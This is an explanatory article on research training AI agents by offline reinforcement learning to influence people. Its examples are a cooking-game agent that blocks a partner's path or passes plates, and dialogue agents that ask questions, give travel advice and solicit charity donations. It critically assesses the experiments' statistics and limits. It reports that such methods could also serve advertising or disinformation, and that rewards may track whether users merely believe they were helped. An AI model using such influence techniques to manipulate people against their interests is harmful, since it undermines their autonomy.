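# Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan on AI agents that learn to influence people and to pursue goals in conversation

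## What did Hong, Levine and Dragan want to build, and for what uses?

Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan are computer scientists who published two papers in 2023 on training AI agents to affect what people do. An agent here is an AI system that acts or speaks in pursuit of a goal. Influence is any effect of its behavior on what a person does, plans or believes, whether or not the person benefits. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an agent and a person share a kitchen in a cooking video game. The agent had learned from recordings of people playing in pairs, and was meant to get its human partner to play in a way that scored more points. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, a small language model learned to explain a concept at the right level or to find out what a traveler wants by training on conversations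 that a larger model had written.

Both papers list the University of California, Berkeley, as the authors' only affiliation. Hong was a doctoral student, and Dragan and Levine advised him. His website, whose latest entries are papers from 2025, still introduces him as their student. He studies offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), in which an agent learns to earn reward from a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no new trials during training. Levine helped shape that field. In 2020 he co-wrote a tutorial on it and the algorithm that the cooking agent uses.

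Dragan studies how people interact with robots and other AI systems. Her speaker biography on Underline, *Anca Dragan*, describes her as an associate professor on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The research organization FAR.AI, on its page *Anca Dragan*, gives her DeepMind title as director. In *What to optimize for*, a lecture of July 2025, Dragan called the choice of what to optimize a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it. The two 2023 papers are mostly about how to optimize. The experimenters fix the goal, and the agent looks for a way of dealing with people that achieves it.

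### Partners who make mistakes

Agents that deal with people influence them, whether or not their designers intend it. A recommender system changes what its users watch, and a robot that stops in front of the stove changes where the cook walks next. A designer can decide whether the agent takes that effect into account when it chooses what to do next.

Dragan had already worked on this with cars. In 2016 she, Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia published *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, about cars that plan around their effect on human drivers, for instance by getting them to slow down and make space. As Hong and colleagues point out, work of this kind could treat people as near-optimal. A driver who sees a car edging into the lane will brake because that is sensible, so the car's plan can rely on it. Programs that play Go rely on a similar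 assumption about the opponent, which is safe in Go because a player who has prepared for the best reply loses nothing when a worse one comes.

Misjudging people does more harm in cooperation, because an agent that counts on a competent partner does badly when the partner is confused. The cooking-game paper opens with a robot and a person making a meal. The person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad only because the tomatoes are close by. The robot is clumsy at plating, so the two would finish sooner if it made the salad and the person plated the main course. To get the person to switch, the robot might put a plate right next to them or even block their way to the tomatoes. A perfectly rational and well-informed partner would already be plating, so the robot would need neither trick. To choose between the tricks, the robot has to know what mistakes real people make and what gets them to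 change what they are doing.

Some researchers had already dropped the assumption that partners act near-optimally, but they used scripted partners instead of people. Xie and colleagues had built LILI, a method that learns a compact description of how a partner behaves and uses it to choose actions. They trained and tested it with partners that followed hand-written rules, and they assumed that a partner changes plan only between games. Hong and colleagues objected that people have too many cognitive biases to write down as rules, and that people change their minds during a game.

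### Learning from a log of old conversations

In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from shortly after ChatGPT's release, Levine explains the technique using the example of a technical help desk. Several experts have been answering customers, and the company has kept the logs. Some experts are friendly and others are technically strong, but none is good at everything. The company now wants an agent to take over.

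The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to write next, given the conversation so far. Its *reward* is the number it is trained to maximize, such as 1 at the end of a chat if the problem is solved and 0 if it isn't. But Levine mentions in passing that a company can usually observe only whether the customer *believes* the problem is solved.

The simplest way to get a policy out of the logs is *behavior cloning*, which trains the agent to copy what the experts did, mistakes included. *Filtered* behavior cloning copies only the most successful chats. To see what both of them miss, suppose that the log contains just three chats:

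1. A customer arrives angry. The friendly expert asks about her day and she calms down, but then he gives her a wrong answer. Reward 0.
2. A customer arrives calm. The technical expert takes him through a long driver repair, and it works. Reward 1.
3. A customer arrives angry. The technical expert launches straight into the repair, and the customer leaves. Reward 0.

Filtered behavior cloning would keep the second chat and throw away the others, and so it would learn nothing about angry customers. Offline RL keeps all three and estimates a *Q-function*, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For an agent that goes on to choose its best-scoring action every time, the estimate has to satisfy

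$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Repairing the driver for a calm customer scores 1, by the second chat. Asking an angry customer about her day earns nothing in itself, but it leads to a calm customer, and from there the best known action is worth 1. With γ at 0.99, the question scores 0.99. Starting the repair while she is still angry scores 0. The agent will therefore calm the customer first and repair the driver second, which no expert in the log ever did. This is *stitching*, the combining of pieces from different episodes into a strategy that no single episode contains. One of the two pieces came from a chat that failed.

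The join in the middle is a weak point because it works only if the customer whom the friendly expert has just soothed is in the same situation as the customer who was calm from the start. The soothed customer may well lose her temper again during the repair. Levine hopes that a large language model, having learned to predict what people type, already represents things like a customer's mood well enough for the match to be sound. He calls this plausible, but leaves open how much it would reduce the data an agent needs.

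A worse danger comes from the word "max" in the equation. The agent has to score every action it might take, including those that nobody in the log tried. Suppose that no expert ever told a customer to erase the whole disk. The Q-function still produces a number for that advice, and the number is a guess. If the guess happens to be too high, the maximum picks it out, and the error then travels backward into the scores of all the actions that lead there. An agent that learns on live customers would try the advice once and get its correction, but offline no correction ever comes. Conservative Q-learning, the algorithm that Levine had published with Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and George Tucker, adds a penalty to the training objective:

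$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Both terms are averages over the log. The first is roughly the highest score that any action gets in a given situation, and the second is the score of the action the expert took. The penalty grows as the first term rises above the second, so training lowers the scores of untried actions, and the weight α sets how strongly. This caution also means the agent will tend to pass over a good move that nobody made in the log, though it can still put recorded moves into a new order.

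Finally, the agent has to infer things it cannot see. A customer's mood and her knowledge of computers both affect how the chat will go, but the log doesn't record either directly, so the agent has to infer them from what she writes. In the paper with the cooking game, the hidden part is the partner's *latent strategy*, meaning the person's current plan or habit. It can change during play, including in response to the agent's actions. If the agent keeps blocking the way to the onions, the partner may give up on onions for the rest of the game, even once the way is clear. In the dialogue paper, the hidden part is more like the customer's knowledge of computers, such as a student's background or a traveler's tastes, budget and family. It differs from person to person, and the agent first has to find it out.

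That job is why Hong, Levine and Dragan wanted to use reinforcement learning for conversation. In 2023, chatbot developers mostly used it to improve single replies. When the user's preferences are unknown, a model trained to give the best single reply will offer its best guess, because a question solves nothing by itself. Over a whole conversation the question is useful, as asking about the customer's day was in the log. The researchers use the term *goal-directed dialogue* for conversation in which the agent chooses each turn for the outcome of the whole exchange.

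### Why not practice on people?

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A Go program can play against itself indefinitely, and its mistakes harm no one. An agent learning how to influence people this way would have to make its mistakes on people, which Hong and colleagues call potentially unsafe and, in many settings, unrealistic. The usual alternative is a simulator, but a simulator of people has to reproduce their mistakes, so the objection to scripted partners applies equally. Recordings of people interacting with each other avoid both problems, because they contain real human mistakes and the agent can learn from them without experimenting on anyone.

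The argument is sound, but it hardly applies to the cooking game, where mistakes harm nobody and one of the rival methods in the experiment trained in a simulator. Hong, Levine and Dragan did without a simulator because they had in mind other settings, where none exists. The argument also covers only training. An agent that has learned offline must still meet its first live person, and until then nobody has seen how people react to the strategy it has put together.

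Offline RL for conversation needs data that cover many kinds of people and many approaches. Hong and colleagues judged that collecting enough varied human dialogues could be too difficult, so they had a large language model write the conversations. This is in some tension with the claim, in the other paper of the same year, that people are very hard to simulate. Their answer is that the model only has to write plausible conversations, including clumsy ones, because they can then use offline RL to learn from these what a good agent would do.

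A year later, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) published *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, a follow-up with Dragan and Levine. They reported that many language models simulate people who are too agreeable and too formal, so the practice conversations turn out better than they should. To correct this, they first trained the simulating model further on dialogues from the task at hand. They also added a second version, trained on only the least successful quarter of those dialogues, to simulate difficult people.

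### Uses, tried and untried

Hong, Levine and Dragan name many more uses than they tried. The table lists the main ones, along with any trials they ran on real people for each.

| Use | Source | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a game partner who lacks information | Hong and colleagues, cooking game | 10 players |
| A physical robot that shares kitchen work | Hong and colleagues, cooking game | None |
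| Teaching a concept at the learner's level | Hong and colleagues, dialogue | 12 users |
| Recommending activities to a traveler | Hong and colleagues, dialogue | 12 users, the same ones |
| Mental health support | Hong and colleagues, follow-up | User study |
| Asking for donations to charity | Hong and colleagues, follow-up | User study |
| Negotiation | Hong and colleagues, follow-up | None |
| Tutoring for exam results, sales, technical support | Levine, essay | None |

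Some of the experiments tested less than the proposed uses involve. In the cooking-game paper, Hong, Levine and Dragan write that agents could serve as coaches, helping people with less knowledge to find better strategies. Coaching should have a lasting effect, but the experiment measured points scored while the agent was playing and did not test whether people played better without it.

Teaching is a similar case. In his essay, Levine imagines a tutor whose reward is the student's result on an exam after the lesson. The 12 users in the dialogue study took no exam. They asked the agent about one of five concepts, all from reinforcement learning, and then rated it from 1 to 5 on how well it had done the task, how natural the conversation was, how good its questions were and how satisfied they felt. These ratings are better evidence of how the conversation went than of how much the users learned,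 because a lesson can feel clear and still teach little.

The introduction to the 2023 dialogue paper lists persuasion among the tasks for evaluation, but the experiments cover only teaching and travel advice. Hong and colleagues tested persuasion in 2024, when they trained one agent to support people in distress and another to win donations for a charity. They describe a good persuader as one who first builds rapport and draws out information in order to argue more successfully later. The donation task was one that other researchers had already made popular as a test of persuasion for social good.

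Levine wrote that the patterns in human behavior that let an agent tutor someone well would also be useful for advertising, sales or disinformation. He expected agents trained by reinforcement learning to be significantly better at such work than the chatbots of the time.

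## How did an agent learn to influence people in a cooking game?

In Overcooked, a video game from 2016, two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many dishes as they can before time runs out. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, a 2019 paper by Carroll, Shah, Dragan and colleagues, introduced a simplified version for research. The kitchen is a grid of tiles. At each step a cook can stand still, move in one of four directions, or "interact" with whatever is in front, such as a pot or a stack of plates. A soup takes three ingredients and 20 steps of cooking. A cook then has to plate it and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. The cooks can't talk, so each can affect the other only by moving around and putting things down.

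The game is easy enough that people usually know what to do next, which leaves an agent little to improve. Hong and colleagues therefore added bonus rules without telling the human partner. In one kitchen, a soup earned double points if the human delivered it. In another, which stocked both tomatoes and onions, a soup earned double points if it contained only tomatoes. The agent's training scores included the bonus. To collect it in play, the agent had to get a person who saw no reason to deliver soups or choose tomatoes to do so.

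### Passing a plate

For each kitchen, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 standard games of 1,200 steps between pairs of people. They added five games in which one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player did not know why. These pairs coordinated badly, as people might in a harder game.

The researchers could train an agent to pursue double points even though nobody in the recordings was playing for them. The recordings show who delivered each soup and what was in it, so the researchers recalculated the rewards as if the bonus had applied.

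To see how this could teach an agent to pass a plate, suppose that a soup is ready and that the recordings contain two episodes, with invented numbers:

1. A player puts a plate on the counter near the partner, but time runs out before anyone uses it. Reward 0.
2. A plate happens to be lying near the partner. The partner picks it up, fills it and delivers the soup ten steps later. Reward 40, with the bonus.

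The researchers set γ, the discount on later rewards, to 0.99. A ready soup with a plate near the partner is then worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 36.2. Putting the plate there takes one more step, so the Q-function gives that action 40 × 0.99¹¹, or about 35.8, even though it earned nothing in the only episode that contains it. If the agent could deliver the soup itself in eight steps, for the ordinary 20 points, that would be worth about 18.5, so the agent passes the plate. Without the bonus, passing would be worth only 17.9, and the agent would deliver the soup itself.

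In the agent's Q-function, the partner's reaction is one more consequence of an action, like the soup cooking, so the agent doesn't need a theory of why people pick up plates. If people in the recordings had picked up nearby plates only two times in five, passing would score about 14 and the agent would keep the plate.

As in the help-desk example, the join works only if people react to a plate that the agent has just put down as they did to one that was already there. The cooking agent cannot tell these cases apart because its view of the kitchen does not include how the plate got there. It sees only 64 numbers that the researchers chose by hand, such as the relative positions of the other player and the nearest plate.

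Hong and colleagues trained the agent with conservative Q-learning, which combines the penalty on untried actions with a term that fits the scores to the recordings. In the version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give for a fixed list of actions, training looks for the Q-function that minimizes

$$\text{penalty}(Q) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

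The penalty is the same as in the help-desk example. The squared term pushes the scores toward satisfying the Q-function equation given there, where Q̂ is the Q-function from the previous round of training. This passes credit for the 40 points back to the earlier move with the plate. The penalty is largest for moves that players rarely made, so a clumsy move avoids the largest penalty as long as somebody made it. The five odd games therefore also help by adding examples of players putting things on counters, which reduces the penalty on that move.

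Kumar and colleagues proved that if the penalty's weight α is large enough, the Q-function will very probably not overestimate the overall performance of the agent's policy, though it can still overestimate the value of single actions. The proof assumes that the agent's surroundings respond as they did in the recordings. In Overcooked, those surroundings include the partner, who may treat an AI differently than another person.

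Ten people then played with the trained agents. Hong and colleagues collected 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. They compared offline RL with behavior cloning, with filtered behavior cloning on the ten highest-scoring recordings, and with Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first train a group of agents through self-play, saving copies along the way so that the group includes both skilled and unskilled players. Then they train a new agent to play well with all of them. In their tests with people, this agent beat one trained against a model of human play, so Fictitious Co-Play was a strong method to compare against. But the half-trained agents it learns from make different mistakes from a competent person who doesn't know about a bonus.

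According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the offline RL agent averaged about 220 points when the bonus was for human deliveries, roughly 50% more than with the next best method. With the tomato bonus, they averaged about 165, roughly double what the other teams scored. The agent also beat both kinds of cloning in the standard game, by a smaller margin. Hong and colleagues explain that cloning cannot do better than the people it copies, and that those people were especially bad at earning a bonus they didn't know about.

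In the researchers' example game, the agent puts a plate on the counter near its partner and goes to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner drops their onion, takes the plate and plates the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no example of this strategy, although players did put plates down and pick them up at other times.

The layout of the kitchen makes this more impressive. The agent found the move in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make and serve soup alone without passing anything. The tomato bonus was in Forced Coordination, which Carroll and colleagues designed so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. Any pair that scored there had already passed things across the counter, so passing would not be a new strategy for an agent in that kitchen.

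### Blocking the onions

Passing a plate when a soup is ready helps almost regardless of what the partner is doing, but standing in front of the onions helps only while the partner is heading for them. Once the partner turns to the tomatoes, the agent should get back to work, so it has to infer the partner's latent strategy and notice when it changes.

Hong and colleagues tested this in two other kitchens where players can get in each other's way, again with double points for all-tomato soups. They recorded 20 new games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. This time, one player in each pair knew the bonus rule, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The researchers did this to encourage the informed player to steer the other, and these recordings did contain attempts at influence, some of them successful. The agent could therefore learn from people how to influence a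 partner, and the experiment tested whether it could also learn when to do so.

Nobody labeled the strategies in the recordings. A neural network called an encoder, f, reads the recent history of the game, h, and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that stands for the partner's strategy. A decoder, d, then uses z to predict the next situation, s′, from the current situation s and the agent's action a. The two networks train together to maximize

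$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(s' \mid s,a,z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)\right]$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions, so z has to contain useful information about what the partner is doing. The second part measures how far the encoder's current distribution is from p₀, its distribution one step earlier. Subtracting it discourages sudden changes in the estimate, on the assumption that people rarely change plans from one step to the next.

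In the appendix, the researchers describe a simplification. The partner's strategy affects the next situation only through where the partner goes, so a decoder could predict most of that situation while ignoring z, the encoder's summary of the strategy. They replaced it with a decoder that receives only z and has to predict which of the six actions the partner takes. The encoder compresses the four most recent situations into eight numbers. Four steps can show which way somebody is walking, but they reveal little about a lasting habit, so "strategy" overstates what the agent infers.

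The agent then learns with conservative Q-learning as before, except that the Q-function becomes Q(s, a, z), so the same move can score differently with different partners. Blocking the onions can score well when the partner seems, based on z, to want them, and badly otherwise. In the researchers' example game, the agent blocks the onions until it infers that its partner is no longer going for them, then returns to its own task.

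The same ten people played 30 games for each kitchen and method. According to Science News Explores, the agent that inferred its partner's strategy did roughly 50% better than the offline RL agent that saw only the current situation. Some of that gain came from simply having a memory. Hong and colleagues also tested an agent that received the recent history directly, with no encoder trained to predict the partner. It also did much better than plain offline RL and behavior cloning, but noticeably worse than the agent with the encoder. The researchers suspect that neural networks learn more easily when modeling the partner and choosing what to do are separate tasks.

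### Did people change what they did?

A high score does not show that the agent changed the person's behavior, because an agent that was simply a fast cook could also score well. When human deliveries earn double, a team gets about 220 points whether the person serves five or six soups or the agent serves eleven.

To check whether the agents did better with people through influence or through their own cooking, Hong and colleagues also paired them with a scripted partner that cannot be influenced. An agent that relies on influence should lose its lead over other agents with this partner. The researchers concluded that the improvement with people did come through influence. The control is a good check on solo skill, but it cannot fully separate influence from ordinary coordination, because an agent that has learned to stay out of people's way or to expect their next move would also lose some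 of its advantage with a scripted partner.

They also compared the first 100 steps of a game with the last 100, and found that teams scored more at the end. The agent could be gradually getting its partner to play better, but scores could also rise because every game starts with empty pots. For example, a team that needs 60 steps to serve its first soup and then serves another every 30 steps will serve two soups in the first 100 steps, at steps 60 and 90, and three in the last 100, at steps 330, 360 and 390. Its score rises by half although neither player has changed anything. Comparing the rise across agents would not fully solve this, because a team that earns double points for each soup also gains twice as many points from the same extra soup.

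People also learn an agent's habits when it isn't trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues saw players do this within a single game. Some of their agents kept to one route when delivering soup, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, measured who delivered each soup when 23 people each played 20 games of Overcooked with an agent that had trained only by playing with itself. The agent stayed fixed throughout and had not been trained to influence people. People still made a larger share of the deliveries as the games went on, while the teams' scores stayed about the same. Under the human-delivery bonus, that increase alone would have raised the score.

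The study demonstrated software for running such experiments and was not presented as a definitive psychological result. The drift also happened over 20 games, whereas Hong and colleagues looked for change within one. But their ten players had plenty of practice, since they played in both experiments and with several agents in each. Learning of this kind could account for part of the rise during a game. Unless the players tended to play with the offline RL agent later, it is a poorer explanation of why that agent beat the others, because the same people played with all of them.

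Later experiments offer ways to reduce these problems. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people practiced alone first, met the agents in random order and played games of 2,400 steps, partly so that the researchers could compare how well teams adapted within a game. The empty pots at the start matter much less in a game that long. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one game with each of six agents after a tutorial. The 2023 experiments had 30 games from ten people, so a few unusual players could change the average a lot.

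### What the game leaves out

The people in these experiments played suboptimally because the researchers had withheld a rule. This is a fair model of a partner who lacks information, but influencing such a partner is easier than overcoming the cognitive biases that Hong and colleagues gave as a reason for learning from real people. Someone who doesn't know about the tomato bonus has no existing objection to using tomatoes, while someone with a firm habit or a mistaken belief may be harder to influence and may resent the attempt. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Overcooked is much simpler than the settings they have in mind, where people make mistakes without anyone changing the rules.

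The method also relied on conditions that might not hold elsewhere. The researchers described the kitchen with hand-made features because they had too few recordings for the agent to learn its own description. Stitching also requires variety in the recordings. If nobody had ever picked up a plate from a counter, the agent would have had no evidence that people do this.

Agents in Overcooked can fail in ways that average scores don't show. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how people played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In the simplest kitchen, if a person left plates on several counters, the agents might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. None of these agents had trained with offline RL, but the plate-passing agent relies on a plate being on a counter.

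The study's largest gap is that no agent had to invent a way to influence people and adjust to its partner at the same time. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent found a way to influence people that was not in the recordings, but it didn't need to work out what its partner intended. In the onion experiment, the agent adjusted to its partner, but it had learned from people who were already trying to influence each other. A robot in a real kitchen would probably have to do both, because people would make mistakes that no recording showed anyone correcting, and they might change their minds halfway through the meal.

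## How did they train a language model to pursue a goal in conversation?

Suppose a travel agency's customer would most enjoy the beach with probability 0.4, a food tour with probability 0.3 and a museum with probability 0.3. A chatbot gets a reward of 1 for recommending the right one. If training scores only the next reply, recommending the beach earns 0.4 on average and asking what the customer enjoys earns nothing. If training scores the whole conversation, asking earns nearly 1, because the chatbot can make the right recommendation a turn later. Levine noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that it almost never asked clarifying questions. He thought this was because it had been trained to give replies people prefer, rather than to achieve a goal.

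Developers can also have human raters reward good questions. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier agent that learned to seek information this way, but the approach works only if raters can tell which questions are useful. Scoring whole conversations removes the need for such raters, but the agent then needs whole conversations to learn from, including ones that fail.

### Inventing the customers

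Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, write the conversations, using a system they call the imagination engine. The system first prompts GPT-3.5 to list the kinds of people the agent might meet. For the travel task, GPT-3.5 listed an adventurer, an indecisive traveler overwhelmed by broad questions, a budget-conscious traveler, a luxury seeker and a parent planning for a family. The researchers combined these personas with 18 activities, such as hiking, yoga classes and food tours.

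GPT-3.5 then writes a conversation between a travel agent and one of these customers. The prompt specifies whether the agent finds something the customer likes, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. This guarantees that the data includes failures, and nobody has to grade the conversations afterward.

GPT-3.5 did not always follow the instruction. In one example, the prompt called for the agent to fail with a customer who loves food and has little money. The customer has already been to Italy and can't afford $1,000 for Spain, but happily accepts when the agent offers a $150 food tour of Paris. With a reward of 0, the agent would have learned from this conversation that looking for a cheaper option leads to failure.

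The engine therefore has GPT-3.5 revise its drafts. In the revision of this one, the agent says that all the food tours are over budget, and the customer leaves to keep searching alone. In the first drafts, people also often described themselves before the agent had asked anything, and an agent that learned from such people would not need to ask questions. So other revision prompts make the person reveal their preferences or knowledge only gradually, as the agent asks.

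The researchers generated 50,000 conversations for each task from a small set of prompts. Five personas, 18 activities and two endings make 180 different prompts, or almost 280 conversations per prompt if the researchers used them equally. The teaching task had only 40 prompts, which combined four levels of background knowledge, five concepts and two endings.

The preset rewards have another weakness, which shows in the teaching task. A lesson there counts as successful if the learner appears to understand it. In the researchers' example of a success, the teacher calls behavior cloning a mix of imitation and trial and error, and the learner thanks the teacher profusely. Behavior cloning involves no trial and error. The mistake remained after the revision, and the lesson still earned the full reward.

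### Choosing a reply

The agent was GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues trained it with Implicit Language Q-Learning in less than three days on a single graphics processor. Charlie Snell, Levine and others had introduced this algorithm in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022).

The cooking agent's algorithm lowers the scores of untried actions, while Implicit Language Q-Learning mostly avoids scoring them. Alongside the Q-function, it learns V(s), an estimate of what situation s is worth, and uses V(s′) where the Q-function equation had the maximum over all next actions. Training fits V only to replies in the data, but sets it closer to the Q-values of the good ones. In this experiment, an error counted four times as much when V was below a reply's Q-value as when V was above it.

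Once training is over, the agent chooses its words by adjusting the probabilities of an ordinary language model:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Here π_base is the language model's own probability for reply a, and β sets how strongly the learned values override it. Suppose that a traveler has just said they like being outdoors sometimes. The base model would respond with a long list of outdoor activities 80% of the time and with a narrower question 20% of the time, and the two replies are equally unevenly spread in the data. The list has a Q-value of 0.4 and the question 0.9. Their average is 0.5, but the extra weight on good replies puts V at 0.65. With β at 4, the two replies get these weights:

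- **List:** 0.8 × e^(4 × (0.4 − 0.65)) ≈ 0.29
- **Question:** 0.2 × e^(4 × (0.9 − 0.65)) ≈ 0.54

Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the list a probability of 35% and the question 65%. With β at 8, the question would rise to 93%, and with β at 0, the agent would talk exactly like the base model. V multiplies both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't affect these probabilities. It matters during training, when it carries credit from one turn back to the previous one.

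For simplicity, the example applies the rule to whole replies, but the agent applies it to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token to which the base model gives a near-zero probability stays unlikely unless its Q-value is much higher than the others. This helps keep the agent's English fluent.

The questions the agent learns to ask depend on the reward. Levine describes an earlier test in which an agent asked questions to work out which picture somebody had in mind. The researchers trained three versions of the agent on the same records. One version lost points whenever somebody answered its question with yes or no, so it had to learn which questions people answer more fully.

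### The 2023 results

Twelve people talked three times with the trained GPT-2 agent and three times with GPT-3.5 on each task, in random order and without knowing which was which. The prompt for GPT-3.5 told it to gather information about the user. These are the average ratings, out of 5:

| Rating | Teaching, GPT-2 agent | Teaching, GPT-3.5 | Travel, GPT-2 agent | Travel, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
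| Accomplished the task | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Natural conversation | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Useful questions | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

In the sample conversations, GPT-3.5 asks about the learner's background in three numbered questions at once. The trained agent asks whether the learner has heard of machine learning, then whether they have ever used a computer or a smartphone, and builds its explanation on the answer. In the travel task, it narrows down what an indecisive customer wants and suggests a botanical garden, which the customer likes. But the agent was supposed to choose from 18 activities that don't include a botanical garden, a kind of mistake that satisfaction ratings would not reveal.

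Hong and colleagues also tested both agents on 50 simulated users, which were copies of GPT-3.5 prompted to play a traveler with one favorite activity. The trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Within the limit of 15 turns, counting both speakers, it eventually succeeded with 86% of the travelers and GPT-3.5 with 82%, a difference of two travelers. It also used 43 tokens per turn, compared with 118 for GPT-3.5. The researchers attribute both agents' high eventual success to the simulated travelers' straightforward answers, which are less vague than those of real people who don't know what they want.

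GPT-3.5 wrote the training conversations, played the test customers and was also the model that the agent was compared with. An agent trained on 50,000 conversations by GPT-3.5 may do well partly because it has learned how GPT-3.5 plays a traveler. The ratings from the 12 people avoid that problem, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because GPT-2 may have learned its short, natural turns just by imitating the training conversations.

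The researchers expected filtered behavior cloning to do about as well as reinforcement learning in ordinary conversations, so they compared the two only on hard cases. For each task, they acted out three openings themselves, using behavior that was missing from the training data. In one, a learner claims to know reinforcement learning but can't follow the explanation. The cloned agent just rephrases it, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning asks another question about the learner's background. In a travel case, the customer worries about the cost. The cloned agent promises to respect the budget but makes no suggestions, while the other agent suggests cheaper shopping.

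The 12 users read and rated these conversations. For accomplishing the task, the reinforcement learning agent averaged 3.9 in teaching and 3.8 in travel advice, compared with 2.4 and 1.6 for the better of the two cloned agents. But in the travel task, the reinforcement learning agent's questions were rated hardly better, at 2.6 against 2.5. The comparison supports the claim that offline RL helps an agent recover when a conversation goes wrong in an unfamiliar way. It can't show how often that happens, because the researchers picked the cases.

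### Rewriting failed appeals

Persuasion is harder to learn from imagined conversations than teaching or travel advice is, because neither people nor language models are reliably good at it. The data may therefore not contain enough successful moves to combine into a better strategy.

In the 2024 follow-up, Hong and colleagues tried to create those moves by looking back at past conversations. They began with 1,017 real dialogues in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. It is easier to see what a fundraiser should have said once the donor has replied. For example, if the donor complains that charities waste money, explaining earlier where the money goes would probably have helped.

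In this method, called hindsight regeneration, the researchers give GPT-3.5 a finished dialogue and ask for three places where the fundraiser could have done better, with a replacement line for each. In one example, the fundraiser had told the donor that any amount would help, and GPT-3.5 proposed suggesting $1 as a starting point. The system picks one of the three replacements at random. A language model trained on the real dialogues then writes the rest of the conversation from that point, and another model estimates the donation by comparing the result with dialogues whose donations are known. The new conversations made the dataset five times its original size, and the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on it, again with Implicit Language Q-Learning.

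Only the part of the conversation before the replaced line comes from a real exchange. The donor never saw the better line, so the agent still learns from a model's prediction of how people would react, though that prediction is better informed than in 2023.

Fifteen people then talked with the agents. Each had $2 and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The new agent collected $0.57 on average, against $0.52 for an agent trained with the 2023 method. Each agent also had 400 conversations with donors simulated by GPT-3.5, and the averages there were $0.85 and $0.64.

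The lead of 5 cents with real people could easily be due to chance, unlike the lead of 21 cents in simulation, which is far too large. Each agent had at most 45 conversations with people, and the standard deviations of the donations were $0.75 and $0.62. If the conversations were independent, the difference between the average donations would have a standard error of about 15 cents.

Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap in simulation to the mix of donors. Half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or skeptical, and the new agent is especially good with skeptics, who were rarer among the 15 people. That may be right, but a simulated donor also loses nothing by naming a higher amount, so it may yield to a good argument more readily than someone with real money at stake.

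Real people and simulated donors ranked the agents in different orders. Real people gave $0.51 to GPT-3.5 when it worked from a list of persuasion strategies, and $0.35 to a model trained to copy the most successful rewritten conversations. Simulated donors gave $0.40 to the first and $0.51 to the second. The figures for real people are noisy, so the reversal might be due to chance, but a developer who relied on the simulation alone would have chosen the agent that raised less from real people.

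The researchers also trained an agent for emotional support and tested it with 15 users. Negative emotion fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.1 for the 2023 method, and users rated the new agent's helpfulness at 4.2, compared with 2.7 for the earlier one. The advantage was clearer than in the donation task. But the users picked a problem from the original dataset to talk about, so they may have been partly acting when they reported feeling better.

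### Advising a larger model

The agents so far were small because training a large model on whole conversations is expensive. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) point out in *Q-SFT* that methods based on Q-functions had proved especially hard to scale to large language models. The companies behind the largest models also did not offer outsiders a way to train them like this.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to guide it. The network learns a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates how likely the conversation is to reach some future g if the agent follows strategy a in situation s. It was trained on 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 asked for donations and collected only $0.21 on average. Each training example consisted of a moment in a conversation (s), the strategy the agent chose there (a) and a later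 moment in the same conversation (g). The network takes numerical summaries of the text as input and has two hidden layers of 128 units.

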